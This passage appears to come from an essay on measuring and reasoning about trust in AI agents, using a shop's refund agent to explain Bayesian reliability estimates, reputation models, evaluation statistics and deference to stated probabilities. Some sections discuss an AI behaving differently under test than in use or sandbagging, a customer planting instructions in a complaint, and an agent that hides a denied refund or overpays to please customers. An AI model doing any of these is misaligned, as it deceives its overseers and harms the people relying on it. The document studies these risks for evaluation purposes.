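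| Expected failures in the next 100 (standard deviation) | 13.6 (7.9) | 10.4 (3.7) |

If the owner is deciding about a single refund, the spread makes no difference, because her average gain depends only on the probability that this refund succeeds. But she usually decides about a whole night of refunds, and they all share the same θ, so if θ is really 0.7, it is 0.7 for every customer. With the short record, she should therefore be ready for a night with far more than fourteen complaints.

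The spread also affects whether she should keep testing. When a botched refund cost $40, she needed a credence of 0.91. The short record would pass that threshold after twelve more correct refunds in a row, while the long record would need thirty. With the short record, a few more checks could easily change her decision, so it may be worth waiting a day for them.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

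Audun Jøsang's subjective logic writes the same state of mind in a way that shows how much evidence lies behind it. With the standard uniform prior, it divides the owner's opinion into three parts that add up to 1:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

After 18 successes and 2 failures, belief is 18/22, disbelief is 2/22 and uncertainty is 2/22. Disbelief and uncertainty are equal here only because the number of failures happens to match the prior weight of 2. With a record of 200 outcomes, uncertainty falls to 2/202, about 0.01.

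To get back to a probability, she divides the uncertainty between success and failure according to a base rate, which is the probability of success she would assign without any evidence. With a base rate of 0.5, the result is 18/22 + 0.5 × 2/22 = 19/22, as before. If she knows that similar agents succeed 80% of the time, she can use 0.8 instead and get 0.89.

An owner who has seen no outcomes has belief 0, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 1. An owner who has seen 500 successes and 500 failures has almost no uncertainty. Both have a credence of 0.5 that the next refund will succeed, but only the second owner has evidence for it.

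The notation is most useful for second-hand evidence. Suppose a friend at another shop reports 18 successes and 2 failures for the agent, and the owner's trust in the friend's reports is 0.5. Subjective logic multiplies the friend's belief and disbelief by 0.5 and moves the remainder to uncertainty. The owner then has a belief of 0.41, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.55, which gives a probability of 0.68 that the agent succeeds. Her doubts about the friend make her less certain about the agent but don't count as evidence that it fails.

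### Confidence and forgetting in reputation models

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which programs with different owners trade and cooperate, adopted the beta model in the early 2000s. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says it will, even though it could gain by defecting. The paper sorts trust models by whether the belief comes from the trustor's own dealings, reports from others, or reasoning about the trustee's motives. The beta model suits the first two sources because both produce counts of successes and failures.

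Jøsang and Roslan Ismail's beta reputation system (2002) adds up a trader's positive ratings (r) and negative ratings (s) and computes a score of (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). Because traders' behavior can change, it also multiplies old ratings by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 at each step. With a factor of 0.9 per refund, a rating from ten refunds ago counts about 0.35 times as much as a new one.

Suppose that the agent with 180 successes and 20 failures gets worse and botches five of its next ten refunds. Without forgetting, the owner's credence falls only to 0.88. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it falls to about 0.6, much closer to the truth. But with that factor, the evidence she keeps can never add up to more than ten refunds' worth, so her credence cannot rise above 11/12, or about 0.92, even if the agent never fails. An owner who needs higher credence than that has to forget more slowly.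 A factor of 0.99 raises the ceiling to 0.99, but her credence then reacts more slowly to changes in the agent's performance.

TRAVOS, a model that Luke Teacy and colleagues published in 2006, gives each trust value a confidence level, which is the probability that θ lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.05, the owner's confidence is 0.51 after 20 refunds and 0.98 after 200. When an agent's confidence is too low, it asks other agents for their experience and gives less weight to those whose past reports proved inaccurate. The original version assumes that the trustee's behaviour stays the same, so it does not discount old evidence.

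Yonghong Wang and Munindar Singh (2007) measure certainty as half the total area between the beta curve and the flat line it starts from. Twenty successes without a failure give a certainty of 0.82, while ten successes and ten failures give 0.56. Subjective logic assigns both records the same uncertainty, 2/22. Wang and Singh's measure better reflects how precisely the owner knows θ, because the 95% range for θ is 0.30 to 0.70 after the mixed record and 0.84 to nearly 1 after the perfect one.

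Ramchurn and Jennings' survey also describes how a trader can cheat such systems by selling poor goods, leaving, and returning under a new identity. Under the beta model, this raises the trader's trust value. A trader with 2 successes and 18 failures has a value of 3/22, or about 0.14, whereas a newcomer starts at 0.5. A prior that gives newcomers a lower starting value removes the incentive, but honest newcomers then take longer to earn trust.

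### Frequentist and Bayesian trust

Frequentist statisticians treat probability as the frequency of an outcome over a long series of trials, not as a degree of belief. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero use this contrast in *Prior to Trust* to distinguish two kinds of trust in AI. For example, two people know that an image classifier has passed its tests, and the classifier then labels pictures of a wolf and a Siberian husky as wolves. The first person accepts both labels, but the second, a dog trainer, rejects the label on the husky.

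According to Petrolo and colleagues, both people have the first kind of trust, because tests have shown that the classifier behaves as expected, with occasional mistakes. They call this kind frequentist because it involves comparing the observed frequency of an output with its expected probability and judging whether the difference is acceptable. The second kind also requires the output to fit the person's background beliefs, which they compare to a Bayesian prior. The dog trainer lacks this second kind of trust because the output does not fit the trainer's beliefs.

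A Bayesian must bring prior beliefs to the test results, but the dog trainer and the other person could share the same prior about the classifier and agree that it will get 95% of its next pictures right. The trainer has extra evidence about one picture. Similarly, an owner who sees her agent refund a jacket that the shop has never sold will have a credence near 0 that this refund was right, but still a credence of 0.86 that the next one will be.

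After a test, a Bayesian can say that θ lies between 0.70 and 0.97 with 95% probability, which is a *credible* interval. A frequentist considers θ a fixed number and gives a *confidence* interval, produced by a method whose intervals would contain the true θ in 95% of repeated tests.

The most common way to compute a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. This method works badly on short records. For 18 successes in 20, it gives an interval from 0.77 to 1.03, although no success rate can exceed 1. For 20 successes in 20, the interval has zero width, which implies that the agent can never fail.

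Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often intervals estimated from language model tests contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random and simulated 200 tests for each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the common method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals from a uniform prior did much better. The simulation favoured them somewhat because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution, but in further runs with mismatched priors they generally still did no worse than the common method.

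These results are stronger evidence against a poor approximation than against frequentism. The Wilson interval, a frequentist method designed for proportions, performed about as well as the Bayesian interval. For 18 successes in 20 trials, both run from 0.70 to 0.97 when rounded to two decimal places. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) adopts a frequentist approach but acknowledges that one of its own recommendations is evidence for Bayesian methods. For a simple record of moderate length, choosing between Bayesian and frequentist methods hardly affects the numbers.

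### When failures are rare

The choice of prior matters much more when the agent has not failed yet. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the probability that the next refund fails after r successes and s failures is (b + s)/(a + b + r + s). Suppose the agent has handled 1,000 refunds without a mistake. An owner who started with Beta(1, 1) puts the probability of failure at 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, while one who started with Beta(1, 0.1) puts it at about 0.01%. Their estimates differ by a factor of about ten because s is 0, which leaves only b in the numerator. If the agent had failed on 100 of the 1,000 refunds, both owners would put the probability at about 10%.

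If a success saves $4 and a failure exposes the customer file at a cost of $20,000, an owner can accept a failure probability of at most about 0.02%. Two owners whose estimates of that probability differ by a factor of ten can therefore reach opposite decisions. If only the lower estimate is within the limit, the owner who holds it should switch the agent on and the other should leave it off.

For tests of language models, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a uniform prior so that the test results alone determine the interval. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, reply in effect that evaluators usually know more than that. For instance, evaluators expect an easy test to produce higher scores than a hard one. Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating such knowledge in a mildly informative prior, where others can criticise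 it. Neither approach removes the factor of ten, because a uniform prior is also a choice of b.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues introduced in 2011, is a safety engineering method for assessors who cannot defend any exact prior. The assessor states only the beliefs she can justify, then uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

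Suppose the owner can justify 90% confidence that the agent botches at most 1 refund in 1,000. She wants to be sure that it botches no more than 1 in 100. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 1,000, the worst rate her belief allows, and the other 10% just above 1 in 100, where a bad agent would be hardest to expose. After n correct refunds and no failures, her confidence that the agent meets her target is at least

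0.9 × 0.999^n / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n)

This is 0.957 after 100 refunds and 0.993 after 300. A uniform prior would give 0.64 and 0.95, because it starts with 1% confidence that the agent meets the target. A conservative estimate therefore assumes the worst case consistent with what she claims to know, and it can be more optimistic than a uniform prior if she claims a lot.

The method also exposes claims that are too weak to be useful. If she could justify 90% confidence only that the agent meets the 1-in-100 target, the least favourable prior would put good agents exactly at 1 in 100 and bad ones just above it. No practical number of correct refunds could distinguish the two, so her confidence would stay at about 90%. To learn from a spotless record, she needs some reason to think that the agent is either clearly better than the target or clearly worse. Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini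 and colleagues later applied the approach to road tests of self-driving cars, where serious failures are also rare.

### A Bayesian method for testing language models

A test of a language model usually contains many different questions, and the model may answer the same question differently each time. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, give every question its own success rate. They run the model N times on each of M questions, update a separate curve for each question, and average the results. When answers are simply right or wrong and the prior is uniform, the estimate for a question with r successes is m = (r + 1)/(N + 2). The overall estimate is the average of the m's, and its standard deviation is

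σ = (1/M) × √[ Σ m(1 − m) / (N + 3) ]

For example, the shop owner might run three test requests four times each and see 4, 4 and 1 correct results. The estimates for the three requests are 5/6, 5/6 and 2/6. Their average is 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The average is lower than the raw accuracy of 9/12, or 0.75, because each request has its own uniform prior, which pulls its estimate noticeably toward 1/2 when there are only four runs.

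The method can also handle more than two outcomes by replacing the beta distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends it to several categories. The owner could then distinguish a correct refund, a request passed needlessly to a human, and money sent to the wrong card, and give each a different weight.

With a uniform prior, the method ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, but it also measures how confident we can be in the ranking. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with true average success rates of 0.608 and 0.6213 on 30 questions. After 80 runs of every question, the estimate still put them in the wrong order about one time in six. It took 199 runs to reach 95% confidence in the order.

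They also compared eleven real models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. On two of the sets, the Bayesian ranking settled into its final order after an average of 44 and 27 runs, against about 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. On a third set, AIME 2025, the ranking never reliably settled within 80 runs. The comparison favors the Bayesian method because it treats the Bayesian ranking after all 80 runs as the correct order, while pass@k ranks models by a different quantity.

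The standard deviation measures uncertainty about these particular requests. If the owner ran each of her three requests a thousand times, it would shrink almost to zero, but she would know very little more about the next customer's request. For that, she needs more requests and a reason to think they resemble future ones.

### Exchangeability

The beta model assumes that past and future attempts are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The owner can test whether she accepts this assumption by comparing her credence in the next refund if the two failures had been the first two of the twenty refunds with her credence if they had been the last two. She can ignore the order and keep only the counts if her credence would be the same in both cases, but not if two late failures would make her worry that something had recently broken.

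A person regards a series of attempts as exchangeable if the order of successes and failures makes no difference to the probability she assigns it. Bruno de Finetti showed that if she regards an indefinitely long series this way, her credences must have the same form as if there were an unknown success rate θ, a prior over it, and attempts that are independent given θ. She does not have to believe that θ is a real property of the agent.

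A count of successes cannot establish exchangeability, which is a judgement about the attempts. Exchangeability can fail in several ways, and a longer record does not always help.

### When the tasks differ from those tested

Suppose the agent handled 380 of 400 routine returns correctly and 2 of 4 disputed ones. The owner could pool all 404 cases and expect the agent to handle the next dispute correctly with probability 0.94. This treats disputes as exchangeable with routine returns, which they probably are not. She could also start from a uniform prior and use only the disputes, which gives an estimate of 0.5 based on four cases.

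A hierarchical model falls between these two. Each kind of task has its own success rate, and the rates come from a common distribution whose average and spread the model also estimates. The model assumes that disputes are exchangeable with each other, and that the kinds of task are too. If the agent does about equally well on most kinds, the estimate for disputes moves towards the estimates for the other kinds. If the kinds vary a lot, it stays closer to 0.5. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

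Luettgau and colleagues applied a hierarchical model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, using its results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rate was 0.47 for coding, with a 95% range of 0.44 to 0.49, and 0.84 for reasoning, with a range of 0.83 to 0.85. A plain average over all the questions is about 0.78 because most of them were reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is halfway between the two rates. For someone who wants to use Claude mainly for coding, the coding rate is a better guide than either overall figure.

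They also claim that hierarchical estimates let us generalise more confidently to new settings, including real-world use. This is true only if the new setting resembles a random draw from the same population of settings, and two domains provide very little evidence of how varied that population is. Their prior assumes that domains rarely differ by more than a few tenths in log-odds, but coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8. Thousands of answers can outweigh that prior for the two domains they tested, but it could make predictions for an untested domain much too confident.

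Later work supports the general approach. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on a test of AI agents and found that the hierarchical Bayesian one gave the most stable estimates. The paper's models are part of the HiBayES software, so this is not an independent check.

### When the system changes after the tests

If the supplier updates the agent, the refunds before and after the update may have different success rates, so their order matters. The forgetting factor can account for this, but it suits gradual change better than a sudden update. If the owner knows the date of the update, she can discount the whole earlier record at once. Weighting 180 successes and 20 failures at one tenth turns them into 18 and 2. Her credence drops only from 0.896 to 0.864, but the spread grows to what it was after twenty refunds,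 so new evidence changes her credence quickly.

The right weight for an old model's record is hard to determine. Hariri and colleagues simulated eight models and a random update to each, and used results from the old versions as a prior for ranking the new ones. A few old runs per question helped when there were few new ones. With 16 old runs, the prior helped at first but hurt as new results came in, because the old evidence still outweighed them. Hariri and colleagues leave practical guidelines on how much old evidence to use to future work.

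The shop owner can discount her old record after an update only if she knows the update happened. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, point out that people learn over time when to rely on a system, and that a silent update can make what they learned obsolete. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", but providers can make many smaller changes without one, and these can still alter how users should treat the results. Announcing every change would overwhelm users with notices. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose that providers track how each update affects the system's performance and other relevant properties, and inform users when a change passes a threshold at which it could affect their reliance on the system.

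### When failures come together

The likelihood θ^r × (1 − θ)^s assumes that refund outcomes are independent given θ. But if the agent misreads the rule on Christmas presents, it may get every such refund wrong in January. Twenty failures with one cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Successes can also share a cause, so 200 correct refunds under a single rule are little evidence about the other rules.

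Bowyer and colleagues describe a model for such clusters. The agent has an overall success rate θ, each cluster has its own rate drawn from a beta distribution around θ, and a number d determines how close the cluster rates stay to θ. When d is small, refunds in the same cluster tend to succeed or fail together. If d is 1 and the owner has 200 refunds in clusters of ten, her record gives only as much information as about 36 independent refunds. In their simulations with clustered questions, only the Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. A standard frequentist correction for clustering failed on small tests.

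A frequentist alternative is to resample the data in layers. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) criticises treating every run of a computer-operating agent as an independent coin flip. Its method randomly draws scenarios from those tested, then software configurations within them, then individual runs, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. Resampling only the runs would leave out the differences between scenarios and greatly understate the uncertainty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates scenarios, task instances and repeated samples for the same reason.

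### When a system recognises a test

In 2015, American regulators found that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI system that can tell a test from ordinary use may also behave differently in each. If it does, its test results are not exchangeable with its results in use, and more testing of the same kind cannot fix this problem.

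Suppose the owner has credence 0.9 that her agent succeeds 95% of the time everywhere, and credence 0.1 that it succeeds 95% of the time in tests but only 60% with real customers. Both hypotheses assign the same probability to the test results, so a thousand successful tests leave her credences unchanged. Her credence that the next real refund will succeed stays at 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.915.

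Luettgau and colleagues mention that a hierarchical model can include the testing condition as a separate factor, for example to compare results with and without sandbagging, in which a system deliberately performs below its ability. The model can then estimate how much the condition changes the success rate, but only if the evaluator has results from both conditions and knows which are which. If the agent treats every situation the evaluator creates as a test, all the results come from one condition.

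The owner can get the missing evidence by checking a random sample of real refunds after the agent has finished them, so that the agent cannot behave differently on the ones she checks. If 18 of 20 sampled refunds are correct, her credence that the agent behaves worse with real customers falls from 0.1 to about 0.002. That figure applies only to the one form of misbehaviour she considered. An agent that mishandles only very large refunds could easily pass a random check of 20, so she should check very large refunds at a higher rate.

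## Trusting the probabilities a system states

A record of checked refunds gives the shop's owner one credence for each kind of request. An agent can also report a probability for each individual case, such as 0.9 that this customer qualifies for a refund. If those probabilities are reliable, she can let the agent pay when the probability is high and send the other requests to her staff.

Trusting the probabilities an agent states is different from trusting its decisions. One agent might decide only 70% of requests correctly but report low confidence in the ones it gets wrong. Another might decide 95% correctly and report a confidence of 0.95 every time, which is accurate but doesn't help a user find the other 5%.

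### Strict deference

The simplest way to trust a stated probability is to adopt it:

P(X | the system's probability for X is x) = x

This rule of strict deference goes back to Haim Gaifman's 1986 conference paper *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, which calls a source that deserves such deference an expert. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle applies the idea to a person's own later credences. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* explains the principle as requiring people to treat their future selves as experts, so that their credence today equals the credence they expect to have later. Someone who thinks that tomorrow morning her credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5 should have a credence of 0.7 tonight.

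Philosophers soon found counterexamples to the principle. According to van Fraassen (1995), most of them resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind. He may expect to be sure, while they sing, that it is safe to join them, but this gives him no reason to believe it now. The owner has a similar reason to ignore a stated probability of 0.99 if she learns that the customer hid instructions for the agent in his complaint.

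Strict deference is also wrong for a source that is merely too cautious. If 95% of the customers to whom the agent assigns a 0.9 probability of qualifying do qualify, the owner should have a credence of 0.95 when she reads "0.9".

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) focuses on another problem, which arises when an expert is "modest", meaning unsure of its own probabilities. Suppose the owner has credence 0.5 that the supplier updated her agent overnight, and she asks the agent how probable this is. The updated version would answer 0.9, and the old version 0.2. If the answer is 0.9, she can be certain that there was an update, so she should not adopt 0.9 as her own credence. The agent cannot conclude this because it is uncertain which of the two numbers is its own. Yet whichever version she has, its probability is closer to the truth than her 0.5, so she should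 be able to defer to it in some sense.

The rule that one should adopt an expert's probabilities has a popular repair. It says to adopt the probabilities the expert would have after learning what its own probabilities are. Dorst and colleagues object that this permits too much. Suppose the updated version of an agent assigns probability 0.2 to having been updated, and the old version assigns 0.8. Either version could work out from its own probability whether it had been updated, so the repaired rule allows the agent's owner to defer to it. But if she let the agent bet for her using its actual probabilities, she would lose every time.

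### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. On their account, you defer to an expert if you would give it "power of attorney", meaning that you would rather have it choose for you than choose for yourself, whatever the decision. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | the system's expectation of X is at least t] ≥ t

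Here E is your own expectation, the average of the possible values of X weighted by your credences. If X is 1 when an event occurs and 0 when it does not, its expectation is the event's probability. Total Trust then requires that when you learn that the system gives the event a probability of at least 0.9, your credence is at least 0.9 too. Applying the condition to −X gives the corresponding upper bound, so if the system gives the event at most 0.1, your credence must be at most 0.1. A cautious expert can pass this test, because your credence can be higher than 0.9, such as 0.95.

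The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possibilities and options, and that the system chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, calculated from its own probabilities and your payoffs. If Total Trust holds, then in every decision problem, delegating is at least as good in expectation as any option you could pick before learning the system's probabilities. If Total Trust fails, there is at least one decision you should make yourself.

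Suppose that when the system expects X to be at least t, you expect it to be clearly less than t. If the system chooses between X and a fixed sum just below t, it takes X whenever it expects X to be at least t. In those cases you expect X to be worth less than the fixed sum, so you would do better to take the fixed sum every time than to let the system choose.

The assumption about payoffs matters a great deal for AI, because an agent trained to please customers may have excellent probabilities and still pay out too much of the shop's money. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to systems whose values differ from the user's. Under this extension, handing over every possible decision is rational only if the system's values agree almost perfectly with the user's. Handing over one kind of decision can still be rational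 with a considerable mismatch if the system is accurate enough or can do things that the user cannot. A simpler option for the shop's owner is to have ordinary software compare the agent's stated probability with a threshold she sets.

### A cautious agent and an overconfident one

Suppose the agent gives half of the customers a probability of 0.9 of qualifying for a refund, and the other half 0.1. Without the agent's number, the owner's credence that a given customer qualifies is 0.5. The owner gains $4 if the agent pays a customer who qualifies, loses $16 if it pays one who does not, and neither gains nor loses if it refuses. By Coleman's rule, the agent should pay when its probability is above 0.8, so it pays the customers it rates at 0.9. The table compares three such agents, using invented numbers.

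| Customers who qualify after "0.9" | Customers who qualify after "0.1" | Strict deference | Total Trust | Average result per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | holds | holds | +$1.00 |
| 95% | 5% | fails | holds | +$1.50 |
| 70% | 30% | fails | fails | −$1.00 |

If the owner decided alone, with a credence of 0.5, she would refuse everyone and end up with $0. She should therefore delegate to either of the first two agents but not to the third.

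The second agent fails strict deference because when it states 0.9, her credence becomes 0.95. Total Trust has to be checked at each possible threshold. Every stated probability is at least 0.1, so for thresholds up to 0.1 she learns nothing, and her credence stays at 0.5, which is high enough. For thresholds above 0.1 and up to 0.9, she learns that the agent stated 0.9, and her credence becomes 0.95, which is also high enough. The agent never states a probability above 0.9, so higher thresholds don't apply. The check from below works the same way, with 0.05 in place of 0.95.

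The third agent fails both conditions. When it gives a probability of at least 0.9, its owner's credence should be only 0.7. An owner who knows its record can still use it by reading its "0.9" as 0.7 and deciding accordingly, but she cannot safely let it apply the threshold of 0.8 to its own number.

The second agent satisfies Total Trust only about whether the customer qualifies. For example, suppose a side bet pays $1 if the agent states 0.9 and the customer does not qualify. Once the agent has stated 0.9, the bet is worth 10 cents by its probabilities but only 5 cents by the owner's. If the agent could buy the bet for 7 cents, it would, and she would lose 2 cents on average. Dorst and colleagues note that if an expert is certain of its own probabilities, Total Trust about everything amounts to strict deference. For such an expert, the two differ only when trust is limited to certain questions.

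For trust limited in this way, Dorst and colleagues leave part of the link with decisions as a conjecture, but we can check it directly for the second agent. If we measure each option's payoff relative to the option the owner would have picked herself, its expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the customer qualifies. The agent's choices at 0.9 and 0.1 each have an expected payoff of at least zero at those probabilities. The line for the choice at 0.9 must also have a slope at least as great as the line for the choice at 0.1, because otherwise the agent would have swapped the two choices. Moving outwards from the stated probabilities to the true frequencies, 0.95 and 0.05, changes the sum of the two expected payoffs by 0.05 times the difference in slope, which cannot be negative. For the third agent the move is inwards, so any difference in slope reduces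 the sum.

Total Trust can also hold when some of the stated probabilities are too high. In an example from the LessWrong post *local trust*, a forecaster named Alice gives rain a probability of 0, 25, 75 or 100%. If you learn that she gave exactly 75%, your credence in rain becomes 70%. If you learn only that she gave at least 75%, it becomes 75%, as Total Trust requires, because her 100% forecasts make up for the overconfident 75% ones. You would rather bet on her numbers than on the credence you had before hearing them, but you would most prefer to bet on your own credence after hearing them.

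Dorst and colleagues also show that you totally trust a system about a quantity exactly when you expect its estimate to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this result to measures that score all of someone's estimates together.

A better score on a single accuracy measure does not guarantee Total Trust. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the customer qualifies, 0 if not), so lower is better. An owner who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose that 75% of customers qualify when the agent states 0.9, and 25% when it states 0.1. The agent scores 0.21, which is better than the owner's score, but it fails Total Trust. If it paid out whenever it stated a probability above 0.8, the owner would lose 50 cents per request.

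### Trusting one's own later probabilities

For one kind of artificial reasoner, trust in its own later probabilities is a theorem. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Roughly, if we ask it today how probable a statement is, given that it will later give the statement more than 0.95, the answer is at least 0.95. This is so even if it now gives the statement a low probability. In simplified notation, the self-trust theorem is

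E[truth of the statement × W] ≳ p × E[W]

The statement counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The weight W is 1 when the later probability is clearly above p and 0 when it is not above p. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the algorithm runs". Dividing both sides by E[W] gives an "at least p" condition like the one in Total Trust.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the weight rises gradually over a short range because a sharp cut-off would make the theorem false. The problem comes from self-referential statements such as "the algorithm's later probability for this statement will be below 0.5". If the later probability turns out to be 0.5 or more, the statement is false, so given that condition the algorithm should assign it probability 0 today, not 0.5. The gradual weight lets the algorithm trust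 its later probabilities in general while still correcting for such paradoxes.

The shop's owner has no such theorem about her agent. She has to compare its stated probabilities with what happens.

### What language models' stated confidence is worth

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, made this comparison on research mathematics. In August 2026 they had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. They later dropped 13 because someone had already settled the problem or its wording was defective. The model then tried to prove or disprove the conjectures, and Khaitan and colleagues had its solutions checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

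The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 conjectures, or 10%, against an average stated probability of 62%. Total Trust concerns the cases in which the stated probability is at least t, so the published results can be regrouped to test it:

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.5 | 87 | 9 | 10% |
| at least 0.6 | 45 | 7 | 16% |
| at least 0.7 | 26 | 6 | 23% |
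| at least 0.8 | 9 | 3 | 33% |

The share solved would have to be at least 50% in the first row and at least 80% in the last. Someone whose credences followed these frequencies would therefore reject both Total Trust in the model's forecasts and strict deference to them. The forecasts were still informative, since the share solved rises with the stated probability. The 17 conjectures rated 0.75 or higher were about three times as likely to be solved as the rest, so a mathematician with limited time could reasonably start with those.

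The model may be less overconfident on problems that somebody else picked. It chose these conjectures because it rated its chances highly, and choosing that way tends to favor problems whose chances it overestimated. Some of the solved problems were also closely related, so the nine successes are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be. Because the list left out conjectures the model rated below 0.5, the results cannot show whether its low forecasts are trustworthy.

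The refund agent's job is also closer to judging an answer one has just given than to forecasting whether one can solve an open problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models judge their own answers, using 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each asked three times. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average and was usually too low. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 55% correctly, with an average gap of 34 points, mostly from overconfidence.

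These average gaps measure departures from strict deference, but they can't show whether Total Trust holds, because a model that is underconfident on average may still be wrong too often when it assigns a probability of 0.95. Before the owner lets her agent pay every refund to which it assigns at least 0.8, she should check what share of the customers in that range qualified.

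## Believing that a system can and believing that it will

The shop's owner may doubt that her refund agent can work out the right refund, or she may think it can but doubt that it will. Her credence that the next refund will be right combines both doubts in one number. Castelfranchi and Falcone object to reducing trust to such a number and describe trust as several separate beliefs. Others had divided trust into parts before them.

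### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who studied trust within organisations, published an influential analysis of trust in 1995. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not she can monitor that party. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) calls this definition classical. The willingness resembles decision trust, and the expectation behind it is a credence.

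Mayer and his colleagues name three things that the trustor looks for. *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness* (Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues, 2024) summarises ability as skill at the task, benevolence as good intentions that go beyond self-interest, and integrity as honest, fair and consistent conduct. A bookkeeper who is good with figures and fond of her employer, but would falsify a tax return for him, has ability and benevolence without integrity. Ability concerns what she can do, while benevolence and integrity concern what she will do.

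This scheme suits machines poorly because software such as a spreadsheet has no intentions or morals. In 2011, Harrison McKnight and colleagues proposed instead dividing trust in technology into functionality (whether it can do the task), reliability (whether it works consistently) and helpfulness (whether it is useful to the person using it).

An agent built on a language model falls between the bookkeeper and the spreadsheet. Whether or not it has intentions in the human sense, its training and instructions incline it towards some of the replies it can write. The agent in the Eon benchmark that follows its operator's orders to hide a denied refund may well have the functionality to write the true reply. Reliability, in the sense of consistency, doesn't capture what is wrong with the false reply, because an agent that sends it every time is consistent.

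### Disposition is not reliability

A system can have the right disposition to do a task without being reliable at it, or be reliable without having that disposition, though "it will do the task" is easily taken to cover both.

Suppose one refund agent always tries to apply the written policy, which is the disposition the owner wants. But it reads 03/04 as the fourth of March when the shop means the third of April, so it often miscalculates the deadline for returns and gets only 85% of requests right.

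A second agent tries to approve every refund, because its supplier trained it to please customers. The shop's order system blocks any payment that the policy forbids, and the agent then sends the customer a standard refusal. With this block in place, the agent gets 99% of requests right. Without the block, its success rate would fall to the share of customers who qualify for a refund, perhaps 70%, while the first agent's would stay at 85%.

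The second agent is the better choice as long as the block stays on. An owner who considered only disposition would instead choose the agent that botches fifteen refunds in a hundred. But the record alone would not show the owner how much depends on the block.

### A trusts B to do something, for a purpose

Castelfranchi and Falcone include the trustor's goal in their account of trust. Herzig, in *A minimal logic of trust*, writes their version as a four-place relation in which *i* trusts *j* to perform an act in order to achieve *i*'s goal φ. The act can also be refraining from something. For example, Herzig trusts TousAntiCovid, the French contact-tracing app, to store his contacts and not to reveal his position to the police.

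The relation holds if four conditions do:

Trust(i, j, act, φ) = Goal(i, φ) and Bᵢ Causes(j, act, φ) and Bᵢ Can(j, act) and Bᵢ Will(j, act)

Here Bᵢ means "*i* believes that". In the shop example, the owner wants the customer to have his money back. She believes that he will have it if the agent sends the payment, that the agent can send the payment, and that it will. The first belief, about causes, is easy to overlook. If the customer has closed his bank account, the agent will not achieve the goal even if it can send the payment and does.

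Herzig formally defines "can" and "will" in terms of control and attempt. An agent "can" perform an act if it controls everything the act involves. It "will" perform the act if it attempts every change the act requires and leaves alone whatever the act is meant to preserve. Something changes only when the same agent both controls it and attempts to change it. In his example, one agent tries to turn on the heating and close the window but controls only the heating. A second agent controls the window but does not try to close it. The heating comes on, but the window stays open because neither agent both controls it and tries to close it.

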